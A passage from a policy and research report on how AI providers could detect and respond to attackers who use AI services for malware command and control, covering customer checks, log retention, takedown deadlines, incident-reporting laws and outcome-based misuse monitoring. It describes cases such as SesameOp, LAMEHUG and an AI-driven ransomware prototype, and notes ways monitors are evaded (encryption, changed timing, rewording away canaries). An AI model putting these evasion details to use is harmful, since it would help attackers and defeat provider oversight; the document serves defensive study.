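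The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025.

Even if finalized, the rule would probably not cover most of the AI services that attackers have used. It applies to rented computing on which customers run software of their choice, and an AI provider's customers use the provider's software. But the rule would apply to someone who rents a server to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. No AI provider can see that use, so the cloud company's check may be the only one.

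Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws on advanced AI impose a general duty on AI providers to verify their customers. Such a duty would mostly affect attackers who open their own accounts. It would not stop attackers who use stolen keys, as the criminal in the Gemini CLI case probably did, or who take over existing accounts, because the real owners would already have passed the check.

Identity checks could seriously harm honest users. Someone asking a chatbot about an illness, an abusive partner or a repressive government has good reason not to show a passport first. Stored copies of passports would also attract thieves. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a break-in at a contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

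Small providers would have the most trouble paying for identity checks, but exempting them would give attackers an obvious place to go. A sensible compromise would leave ordinary chat anonymous and require more proof of identity for riskier functions. A working payment method might be enough for a small API account, and providers could require identity documents only for the tools most useful for breaking into computer systems.

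### Limiting functions for unverified users

A provider can also require checks for particular functions. For example, Check Point proposed requiring a login for web fetching, and OpenAI vets defenders. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safety measure, but leaves the choice to the provider.

Most anonymous visitors would hardly notice if an assistant showed them only cached pages. This limit would prevent little harm, because an attacker could still log in with a throwaway account or relay traffic through Cloudflare. But it would inconvenience users so little that it is easier to justify than an identity check on every user.

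Limits on models that can find weaknesses in software are harder to design, because security researchers need the same functions as attackers. Verifying users helps researchers at large companies, who can point to an employer and a contract, but it may exclude students, freelancers and people in countries the provider doesn't serve. Providers could accept other evidence, such as published findings or a client's written list of systems to test, though reviewing it would take staff time and impostors could forge it. Researchers who are refused should at least be able to appeal to a person.

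### Keeping records long enough

Attackers often go unnoticed for months, as in the SesameOp case and the study by Yao and colleagues. OpenAI usually keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, so the logs may not cover the start of an attack. A provider might then be able to close the account but not identify which machines had used it in the first months.

Existing record-keeping law doesn't fill this gap. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping automatic logs covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not general-purpose models as such. US authorities can require online services to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, but this doesn't recover records the provider has already deleted.

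act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a similar concern at the European Commission. Evidence of a serious incident is often scattered and may be overwritten before the provider learns what happened. The Commission therefore considers it essential that providers track relevant information before an incident occurs.

The main objection to requiring providers to retain data is privacy. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies store data about everyone's communications, and a duty to keep every chatbot conversation would invite the same challenge. A narrower duty would cover activity records: login times, internet addresses, the functions an account called and the names of the objects it stored. In the SesameOp case, these records would have been more useful than the encrypted messages.

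A year of activity records would cover most of the delays that Yao and colleagues measured. These records are still sensitive because they show when and from where someone used a service, so the law would need to restrict providers' other uses of them. Providers could delete the content of conversations much sooner, keeping it longer only when a classifier flags an account or they receive a credible report.

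### Acting on a report within a deadline

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already gives hosts in the EU a strong reason to act on a clear report, but it doesn't set a deadline in hours. Lawmakers have set such deadlines for other material. A US law of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, and the EU allows one hour for terrorist content after an order from the authorities. A reviewer can often recognise this material on sight, but needs evidence from the malware to identify a server address hidden in a meaningless string.

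The closest precedent for malware comes from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. It has contracts with registrars, which sell the names, and with registries, which run endings such as .com. Since April 2024, these contracts have required a company with actionable evidence of abuse to act promptly to stop or disrupt it. The duty expressly covers botnets and malware, so it applies to ordinary command and control (C2) when the attacker uses a domain name. The contracts set no fixed deadline for a takedown.

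Early results were weak. DNS Research Federation's *Abuse Mitigation* describes a system that tracks about 10,000 daily reports of phishing, malware and scams. Registrars or registries acted within 24 hours on about 3% of reports in early September 2024 and just under 10% by the start of November. Registrars took more than three-quarters of these actions. The federation says most such attacks last no more than a day, and some only two hours, so many takedowns after 24 hours presumably came too late to prevent the damage.

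The increase is weak evidence that the new duty worked. The measurements began five months after the duty took effect, so there is no figure from before it to compare, and two months is a short time. The 10% also leaves out removals by hosting companies, and some reports concern hijacked websites, where suspending the whole domain would be a poor remedy. But the duty clearly didn't produce quick action in most cases. More than a year after it began, for example, WebNIC refused to suspend a C2 server's domain.

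A duty on AI providers to act on abuse reports could set a deadline and specify what event starts it. If a report includes the malware and the API key inside it, the provider can look up the account and check whether its activity matches the malware. A day seems enough to suspend that key. A provider would need longer to find related accounts or to judge a report that contains only a suspicion.

A small company with no weekend staff might need three days to respond to a report, but there is little reason to exempt it altogether. It would have work to do mainly when it received a report, whereas it would have to run identity checks on every customer.

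Deadlines can cause mistakes. A reviewer with an hour left may delete an account before reading the report, and someone could send false reports to get a competitor's account closed. Suspending an API key is easier to reverse than deleting an account, so the deadline should apply to the suspension. Investigators sometimes want to watch an attacker before cutting them off, so the law could let investigators extend the deadline if they record the reason and warn known victims in the meantime.

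Takedowns are also harder than identity checks to evade by switching providers. An attacker who fails an identity check can try another provider before infecting anyone. Once victims are infected, the implants on their machines may be unable to switch to the attacker's new account, as with most of the dead drops that Fuller and colleagues studied. A quick suspension can therefore protect some current victims even if the attacker opens a new account the same day.

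### Warning the people affected

Data-breach laws usually make the organisation that lost the data responsible for telling those affected, but a company with an undetected implant doesn't know it has lost any. The AI provider may know, because an attacker's account can contain a list of infected machines, as the account used for SesameOp probably did. Neither the AI Act nor the DSA clearly required OpenAI to warn the owners of those machines.

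A duty to warn the owners of infected computers would require little extra work once an investigation had produced their names or addresses. The provider could send the list to national cybersecurity agencies or to the Shadowserver Foundation, which already notifies network operators of infections, instead of contacting every owner itself. An unexpected email saying "your computer is infected" looks like a scam, and sending warnings through these organizations would avoid that problem.

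Providers would still make errors. An address might belong to a researcher running the malware in a laboratory, or to a mobile network with thousands of customers. A warning could also reach the attacker, who may be reading the victim's email. These risks justify a short delay and letting the provider say how confident it is, but they don't justify withholding the warning.

When an attacker uses a customer's stolen key, the provider should also warn that customer, which is easier because the provider already has their contact details.

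### Reporting serious incidents to the authorities

The newest AI laws concentrate on this duty, and most of them reach very little ordinary C2.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

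The duty to report serious incidents applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers that follow the Code must assess, among other risks, the risk that a model will enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.

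Under the Code's timetable, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), providers submit a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the matter is resolved. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the example in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

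The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires incident reports to cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and any safeguards that failed, which is more than most companies have published about attacks. Providers must also look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, so they cannot rely only on their own classifiers.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 would probably qualify as a serious breach. A botnet that steals passwords from home computers might not, unless the total damage was large. The duty would not cover SesameOp, no matter how much its operators stole, because the duty concerns a model's role in an incident and no model was involved. The reports go to the authorities, who might not warn the victims.

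California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

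SB 53 does not cover the case of the criminal who controlled a dental clinic's computers through Gemini, because he typed the instructions himself and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. CLOSEDQUORUM, whose models vote without a person, might meet the law's test on oversight, but it would also need to cause losses on the scale of NotPetya, the malware that spread around the world in 2017. SB 53 also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and this exclusion would probably apply to LAMEHUG's commands.

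New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines catastrophic risk the same way California does, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, but its reporting deadline is much shorter. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Faster reporting of billion-dollar attacks is valuable, but it doesn't help the owner of a machine infected by an ordinary infostealer.

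Both states apply their laws to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold measures the computing used in training, not hacking ability, so a capable model trained more efficiently could be exempt.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. It is the first to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These audits could also check how quickly a provider acts on abuse, if a law set a standard for it.

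| Rule | Who must comply | Does it reach ordinary C2? |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN's contracts | Domain registrars and registries | Yes, if the attacker uses a domain name |
| Digital Services Act | Companies that host users' content in the EU | Yes for stored messages, once a report is clear enough; doubtful for a model's answers |
| US cloud proposal of 2024 | Cloud companies and their foreign resellers | It would identify customers who rent servers, but it is not in force and probably excludes most AI services |
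| AI Act and its Code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Only when a model contributes to a serious incident |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | No, only catastrophic harm |

Supporters of these laws see disclosure as a first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for letting developers choose their safeguards. It is less convincing for the handling of abuse reports, since disabling a stolen key or answering a complaint takes much the same work whichever model the company sells.

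Congress may override the state laws before they have produced much evidence. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objects that the draft does too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws but would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, that duty could apply to an ordinary botnet, which none of the state laws covers.

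### Matching duties to companies

The state laws and the EU's reporting duty depend on how large a model is, which is a poor guide to its usefulness for C2. SesameOp didn't use a model, Copilot only had to repeat a web page, and CLOSEDQUORUM needed an answer from a short list. Capability matters far more when an agent carries out most of a break-in, as Claude Code did in the 2025 espionage campaign. It makes sense to require stronger checks before giving unknown customers such an agent, but a duty limited to the most capable models would miss most of the cases known so far.

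Lawmakers could instead base a provider's duties on what its service does. A company that stores customers' data would keep activity records and remove an attacker's messages after a report. If its assistant fetches web pages, it would limit anonymous use and block known malicious domains. If its model writes commands, it would also examine requests and answers. This approach covers SesameOp and applies equally to Dropbox. However, one AI product may do all three in a single session, and a detailed list of functions would soon be out of date. OpenAI, for example, retired the Assistants API nine months after Microsoft reported that SesameOp used it.

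Duties can also grow with what the provider knows. Knowing only that criminals use AI would create no duty to act against any particular account. A report with the malware and key would start the deadline. A confirmed attack would add duties to warn victims and look for linked accounts. This approach is the fairest for small firms and the least intrusive for users, but it could reward a company for never looking for abuse. To prevent that, every provider should have a working channel for reports, and a provider that leaves its own classifier's warnings unread for weeks should not be able to plead ignorance.

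The best arrangement probably combines function, knowledge and capability. A provider's function would set its basic duties, its knowledge would trigger urgent ones, and capability would be used only to decide who gets the most dangerous tools. Each duty has to fall on a company that can carry it out, which is often not the company that trained the model. In the LAMEHUG case, Hugging Face could have disabled the tokens, but Alibaba, which developed the model, could not.

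| Duty | Developer of the model | Company that runs the model | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check customers | Only those it serves directly | Its direct customers, including resellers | Yes; often the only company that deals with the end user |
| Limit risky functions | Can train the model to refuse, though users can alter an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, where it controls the application |
| Keep records | None to keep if others run the model | Requests, keys and addresses | Which customer sent which request |
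| Act on a report | Can improve later versions | Can disable the key or the reseller's whole account | Can disable one customer |
| Warn victims | Rarely has the information | Yes, if the requests or stored data identify them | Yes, if it keeps logs |
| Report incidents | Yes, including weaknesses in the model | Yes, for the accounts involved | Yes, but it may see only part of an attack |

One company often fills more than one of these roles. Google, for example, both develops and runs Gemini. Companies that rent out computing without running the model have a smaller role, because they usually can't see what customers do on a rented server. But they can check who rents the server and shut it down after a report of misuse.

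Resellers are the weakest part of the chain, since some neither check identities nor keep logs. The law might never reach them, but the AI companies that supply them can bind them by contract. ICANN does this with domain registrars, including those in countries where no law imposes the same duties. An AI company could require a reseller to keep records and to cut off a reported customer within a day, and could close the reseller's whole account if it didn't comply. Honest resellers would have to pay for record-keeping, and their customers would lose some privacy.

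No contract binds an attacker who runs a model on someone else's exposed server. Someone would have to tell the server's owner or hosting company, which would then have to secure the server.

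## How to monitor for misuse by its outcomes

A provider has to recognise an attack before it can cut off the attacker or warn the victims. Content-based monitoring examines the wording of requests and answers, while behaviour-based monitoring examines an account's activity, such as which functions it calls and how often. Outcome-based monitoring starts from effects in the world, such as an infected machine or a stolen file, and traces them back to an account.

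AI providers already monitor content and behaviour. Outcome-based monitoring is a design proposal, although providers run several parts of it.

### What each kind would have caught

| | SesameOp's account at OpenAI | An implant that asks a model what to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based | Nothing, because the messages were encrypted and no model ran | The request, if its wording gives away the purpose; LAMEHUG's requests for routine commands might have passed |
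| Behaviour-based | Possibly, because the account kept creating and deleting assistants without running one, though it made few calls | Possibly, if many addresses send the same question, though ordinary automated products do this too |
| Outcome-based | The account, but only after investigators found the malware | The account, once someone finds a copy with a working key; the public CLOSEDQUORUM sample had only placeholders |

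Outcomes can show whether a request was misuse when its wording leaves that unclear. For instance, a report from the dental clinic would have disproved the Gemini CLI user's claim that he was an authorised tester. But such reports arrive late, often from people who don't know that an AI service was involved.

Some providers have traced harm back to an account while investigating a particular case. OpenAI closed the SesameOp account after Microsoft's report, and Anthropic has investigated tips from outside researchers. But no AI provider appears to have described a routine for comparing all its suspicious accounts with outside evidence, recording which suspicions were right and correcting its detectors accordingly.

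*Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) recommends some of the components for organisations that run models on their own computers. These include request logs, alerts for unusual volumes or hours of use, and shared rules that describe patterns of abuse. The paper does not test these measures. Shared rules could be especially useful against CLOSEDQUORUM, because its four providers could each look for the same pattern without seeing one another's logs.

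### Recording activity and linking accounts

The design begins with a minimal activity record that leaves out the text of messages. The record should include which key made each call and whether a model ran, along with the times, addresses, functions and object names that a retention law might cover. OpenAI already records more by default. Its abuse-monitoring logs cover all use of its API features and may contain prompts and answers. If a similar policy applied in 2025, OpenAI had a log of SesameOp's calls even though no model ran.

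The provider then links accounts and keys that probably belong to the same person. Two accounts that share a payment card are probably connected, but two that share an internet address may belong to different students at the same university. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the usefulness of monitoring across requests depends on how much related activity the provider can link.

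*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool of the same name, which finds links between users' requests. A Claude model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups summaries with similar meanings, and another model describes each group. For general research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts and removes any description that still contains private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off these last two protections, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts.

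In one such group, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude. Running Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy.

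Clio would have missed SesameOp because SesameOp held no conversations with a model. Clio might be better at detecting an implant that sends the same question from hundreds of machines. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and doesn't show what people do with Claude's answers.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside institutions each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. When the tool reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, Anthropic passes the grouped data to its safeguards team. But the tool's descriptions can make a group of conversations look worse than it is. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the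 model's instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly state a harm. Such a description is a reason to investigate but isn't enough to justify a ban.

Linking requests also matters within one account, because each request in a harmful project may look innocent. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much linking helps. They took questions that safety-trained models refuse, mostly about biology, and questions that the models answer freely, and broke both kinds into smaller requests. They then tested whether a detector could tell the two sets apart.

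The researchers scored detectors by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. A standard safety classifier scored 0.60, and training it on similar examples raised this to 0.76. They then had models judge whole users instead, using up to 30 of the most suspicious requests in each user's history. The trained classifier improved only to 0.79, but a larger model rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

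These results support monitoring whole accounts, at least with a capable model as the judge. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. But the test assumed that the provider could connect all of a user's requests, and precision (the share of flags that are correct) fell as the share of harmless requests in the history grew.

### Why most flags are wrong

The provider can now flag unusual patterns for review. Most of these flags will be wrong, even with a good detector, because attackers are so rare.

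Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent users. Even at those rates, it produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% are right. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would shut out about 11 innocent users for each attacker. Reviewing the flags at 15 minutes each would take one person working full time almost seven weeks.

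Now suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged users, one that flags 80% of attackers and 1% of innocent users. If the two checks are independent, 72 attackers and 10 innocent users remain flagged, so 88% of the flags are correct. But the provider now misses 28 of the 100 attackers instead of 10.

| | Attackers | Innocent users | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | |
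| After the detector | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| After an independent second check | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| After a second check that repeats many of the detector's mistakes | 72 | 200 | 26% |

The same calculation works with odds. Before any check, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 9,999. The detector flags attackers 900 times as often as innocent users (90% ÷ 0.1%), which raises the odds to about 0.09 to 1. The second check keeps flagged attackers 80 times as often as flagged innocent users (80% ÷ 1%), which raises the odds to 7.2 to 1, a probability of 88%.

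Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the second check works as well on flagged accounts as on others, and often it won't. For example, if the detector looks for automated activity at night and the second check looks for calls at regular intervals, a company's overnight backup program could trigger both. If the second check keeps 20% of the innocent users the detector flagged instead of 1%, 200 of them remain flagged, and only 26% of the remaining flags are correct. The same thing can happen with two classifiers trained on the same examples.

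The result also depends on how common attackers are. If there were 10 malicious accounts instead of 100, fewer than 1% of the detector's flags would be correct. Even after an independent second check, only about 42% of the remaining flags would be correct.

### Matching flags with evidence of harm

A good second check uses information the detector didn't have. Evidence from a victim's computer is a strong candidate because it comes from outside the provider's logs.

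Incident responders can supply the most evidence: the malware, the key inside it and the times when the machine was infected. An analyst who has only the malware file can still supply the key. Victims' complaints show that someone suffered harm, but they rarely identify an account. The dental clinic's network, for example, showed no connection to Gemini.

A provider can also trace evidence of misuse back to an account. If an investigator supplies an API key, the provider can examine one account instead of a million, which largely removes the base-rate problem.

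The provider has to guard against false reports, since anyone can put a leaked key into a file and call the file malware. It should check whether the key's account did what the malware does, at the times when the victim's machine was infected. A forged report is unlikely to match on both counts. Even if the report is false, the provider should suspend the key if it works, because a stranger has a copy.

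Outside evidence isn't always independent of the detector. When malware uses a stolen API key, the account behaves strangely and the key turns up in a malware analysis, but the account's owner is a victim. Both signals correctly point to an attack, but neither shows who is responsible. A researcher who runs malware in a laboratory can produce the same two signals. Someone therefore has to work out who was using the key before the provider bans the account.

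Some outcomes become known only after the provider has deleted the matching records, and others never do. Victims of espionage may not learn that they lost anything, and a company that does find out may not disclose it. A provider should therefore treat a flag without outside evidence as unresolved. Suppose evidence turns up within a year for only 30 of the 90 attackers the detector flagged. If the provider counted every other flag as a false alarm, it would conclude that less than 3% of flags were correct, when the true figure was 8%. It might then retrain the detector to ignore the attackers who leave the least evidence.

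### Documents that reveal their own theft

Organisations can prepare some evidence in advance by hiding identifiers in their files. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to do this within a file's text. An AI provider would scan incoming text before a model read it, and if it found an identifier that an organisation had registered, it could block the request and raise an alarm. The provider wouldn't need a copy of the file, and the identifier wouldn't reveal the file's contents.

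The method has two versions. One makes invisible changes to the characters of an existing document. The other generates a decoy document whose wording encodes the identifier, then adds some of the same invisible changes.

The researchers tested each version on 100 files. After ordinary copying and standard text clean-up, they recovered the identifier from all the marked documents and 99 of the decoys. After deliberate attempts to remove it, they recovered it from 97 of the decoys but none of the marked documents. A complete rewording removed it from both versions.

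False matches are extremely unlikely. The researchers ran their decoders on 100 unmarked documents and found no match in 800 attempts. For one verification method, they calculate that the chance of an accidental match is below 1 in 10³¹, even with ten million registered identifiers. At that rate, a provider could scan a trillion legitimate requests without expecting an accidental match, so the base-rate problem almost disappears.

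Even a genuine match doesn't prove theft, because an employee who pastes a marked report into a chatbot for a summary triggers the same alarm as an intruder. Decoys give better evidence because employees have little reason to use them.

The researchers also tested the method against their own prototype of AI-driven ransomware. They gave the ransomware 288 files, including two that could carry marks, and passed its requests to the model through a filter. The attack finished in about three minutes when the filter was inactive. Once activated, the filter recognised a mark in file contents that the ransomware sent to the model for analysis, after 63 seconds with a marked document and 113 seconds with a decoy. It then blocked all further requests, and the ransomware encrypted nothing. The test shows that the parts work together, but it used one run per version and decoys with tempting names, so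 it doesn't show how often they would stop a real attack.

Marked documents would help only when an attacker sends readable files to the model. They could help against NIK C2, whose operators can ask OpenAI's model to analyse stolen data. They would not have helped against SesameOp, which encrypted its results, or LAMEHUG, which sent stolen documents to the attackers' own server.

Checking for invisible characters takes less than a thousandth of a second per request, while the full check for decoys takes about a fifth of a second on a graphics processor. Raz and colleagues suggest stopping at the first match to save time. That would help little, because almost no request contains a match. A provider would have to run the full check on nearly every request or give up some of the protection. Providers would also have to agree to take part. The researchers used their own filter and did not specify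 how organisations would register identifiers and receive alarms.

### From throttling to a ban

The provider's response should depend on the strength of the evidence and on how much harm a mistake would do.

| Evidence | Action | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual pattern | Review by a person, perhaps with lower usage limits | Some delay for the customer |
| A pattern that the reviewer can't explain | A fresh login, or a pause on one function | The customer loses that function for a while |
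| A working key found in malware | Suspend the key and contact the customer | The customer has to replace a key that had already leaked |
| Activity that matches the malware, and no sign of a stolen key | Ban the account, review linked accounts and warn victims | The customer loses the service |

Throttling makes most sense when an attacker runs many requests through a model, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025. For command and control (C2), suspending the API key is usually the better temporary step, because it breaks the channel.

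A person should decide whether to ban a customer, and the customer should be able to appeal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing an account that someone's business depends on might qualify. Whoever handles the appeal should be able to see the outside evidence, since the customer may have a simple explanation, such as a contract to test the supposed victim's network.

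The provider then records how each case ended and uses the results to correct the detector. A successful appeal shows that a flag was wrong. An outside report about an unflagged account shows what the detector missed. Carefully reviewing a random sample of unresolved flags would also help, because cases with outside evidence aren't typical of the rest.

Anthropic has used Clio to look for errors in its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. Where they differed, the researchers found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged harmless programming questions about security. This is useful to know because honest security researchers are among the customers most likely to resemble attackers. But the ratings and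 the flags are both based on wording, so they may share some mistakes, which confirmed outcomes would reveal.

### The design applied to SesameOp

In the SesameOp case, the activity record would have shown an account that stored, read and deleted objects but never used a model. Microsoft found that the key was built into the malware, so every machine infected with that copy would have appeared under the same account. Linking accounts would mainly have helped to find any others the operators had.

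A detector could have flagged that combination. The absence of model use is a more dependable sign than the timing of the calls, because the operators could change the timing by sending the malware a new waiting time. The flag would have justified a review but not a ban.

The outside evidence came from Microsoft. With a copy of the malware, OpenAI could check whether the account contained objects named after the infected machine and whether the calls came while the malware was running. A match on both would leave very little doubt that the malware had used the account.

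OpenAI would then suspend the key, preserve the stored objects and find out whether the key belonged to another customer. If it didn't, OpenAI would ban the account and use the object names and internet addresses to warn the owners of any other infected machines.

Finally, OpenAI would search its records for other accounts with the same pattern. If the search found 500 accounts and almost all belonged to honest users, the pattern would be too broad to use on its own. If it found five, a person could examine each one.

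The design probably wouldn't have exposed SesameOp much before Microsoft did. It would have helped mainly afterwards, through a quicker response, warnings to other victims and a search for related accounts.

### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't normally store their prompts or answers. The provider may still keep some information for safety. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

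Zero-retention agreements hinder monitoring less when attackers use an AI service to store messages, because each message has to stay on the provider's servers until the implant collects it. OpenAI warns that some features may store customers' data even with zero retention switched on. The agreements hinder monitoring more when implants query a model, since each request can be deleted once the model has answered. An attacker with a throwaway account is unlikely to get OpenAI's approval for zero retention, but might steal an API key from a customer who has it.

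In 2026, AI providers and their business customers disagreed over how much data providers need for safety monitoring. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep its most capable models' prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, starting 9 June. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a rival approach OpenAI announced in August to look for misuse across related requests without ending zero retention.

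OpenAI's Private Safety Processing keeps the content on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Software examines the content and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI says its staff can't see the content even after a flag. Customers can investigate an alert in their own records and choose what to share if they appeal. This protects confidential work, but a wrongly flagged company may have to reveal some of that work in its appeal.

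Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic backed away from its data retention requirement in September after businesses objected. Anthropic is phasing in a system from autumn 2026 that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

Storing records under the customer's control works well when someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to find the thief and can search the records. But if the customer is the attacker, or a reseller who would rather not know about misuse, the provider has only the warning signals and any activity records it keeps itself.

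Providers can do much of their outcome-based monitoring without storing the content of requests. Once an investigator supplies an API key, the provider mainly needs to know when someone used it, from where and for what functions. For malware that sends fixed text, as LAMEHUG did, a provider could also keep a fingerprint of each request, a short code calculated from its wording, and later compare it with the fingerprint of text found in a malware sample. The comparison would fail if the wording changed at all, and customers might object that storing even a fingerprint breaks a promise to keep nothing.

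### Privacy limits on the analysis

Privacy law also limits what a provider can collect from customers and investigators. The GDPR accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary. This makes the minimal activity record easier to justify than keeping every conversation. It also affects what incident responders should send, since their full report may name employees or patients and the provider usually needs only the malware, the key and the relevant times.

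Summaries of conversations can leak private information even when their designers try to prevent it. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested this on their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. They added conversations designed to make Clio's summaries reveal what a particular person had discussed. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the dataset was large.

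Anthropic had commissioned a privacy audit from researchers at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed. The company thinks planting conversations is impractical, partly because outsiders learn a study's dates only after it ends. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance. The audit doesn't settle the disagreement, because its researchers worked from finished summaries and couldn't plant conversations.

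The privacy risk is different when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, so an outsider who planted conversations would usually have no summary to read. But it also switches off some of Clio's protections, so users' privacy depends more on which employees have access.

*Urania* (2025) presents a system similar to Clio but with stronger privacy protection, a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. This guarantee limits how much any one user's data can change the results, so a reader can learn very little about that person. The method suits statistics about large numbers of users but is poor for finding an attacker, because it hides a rare malicious account as effectively as an innocent one. A provider could use it for the misuse figures it publishes, while a few authorised investigators work with individual accounts.
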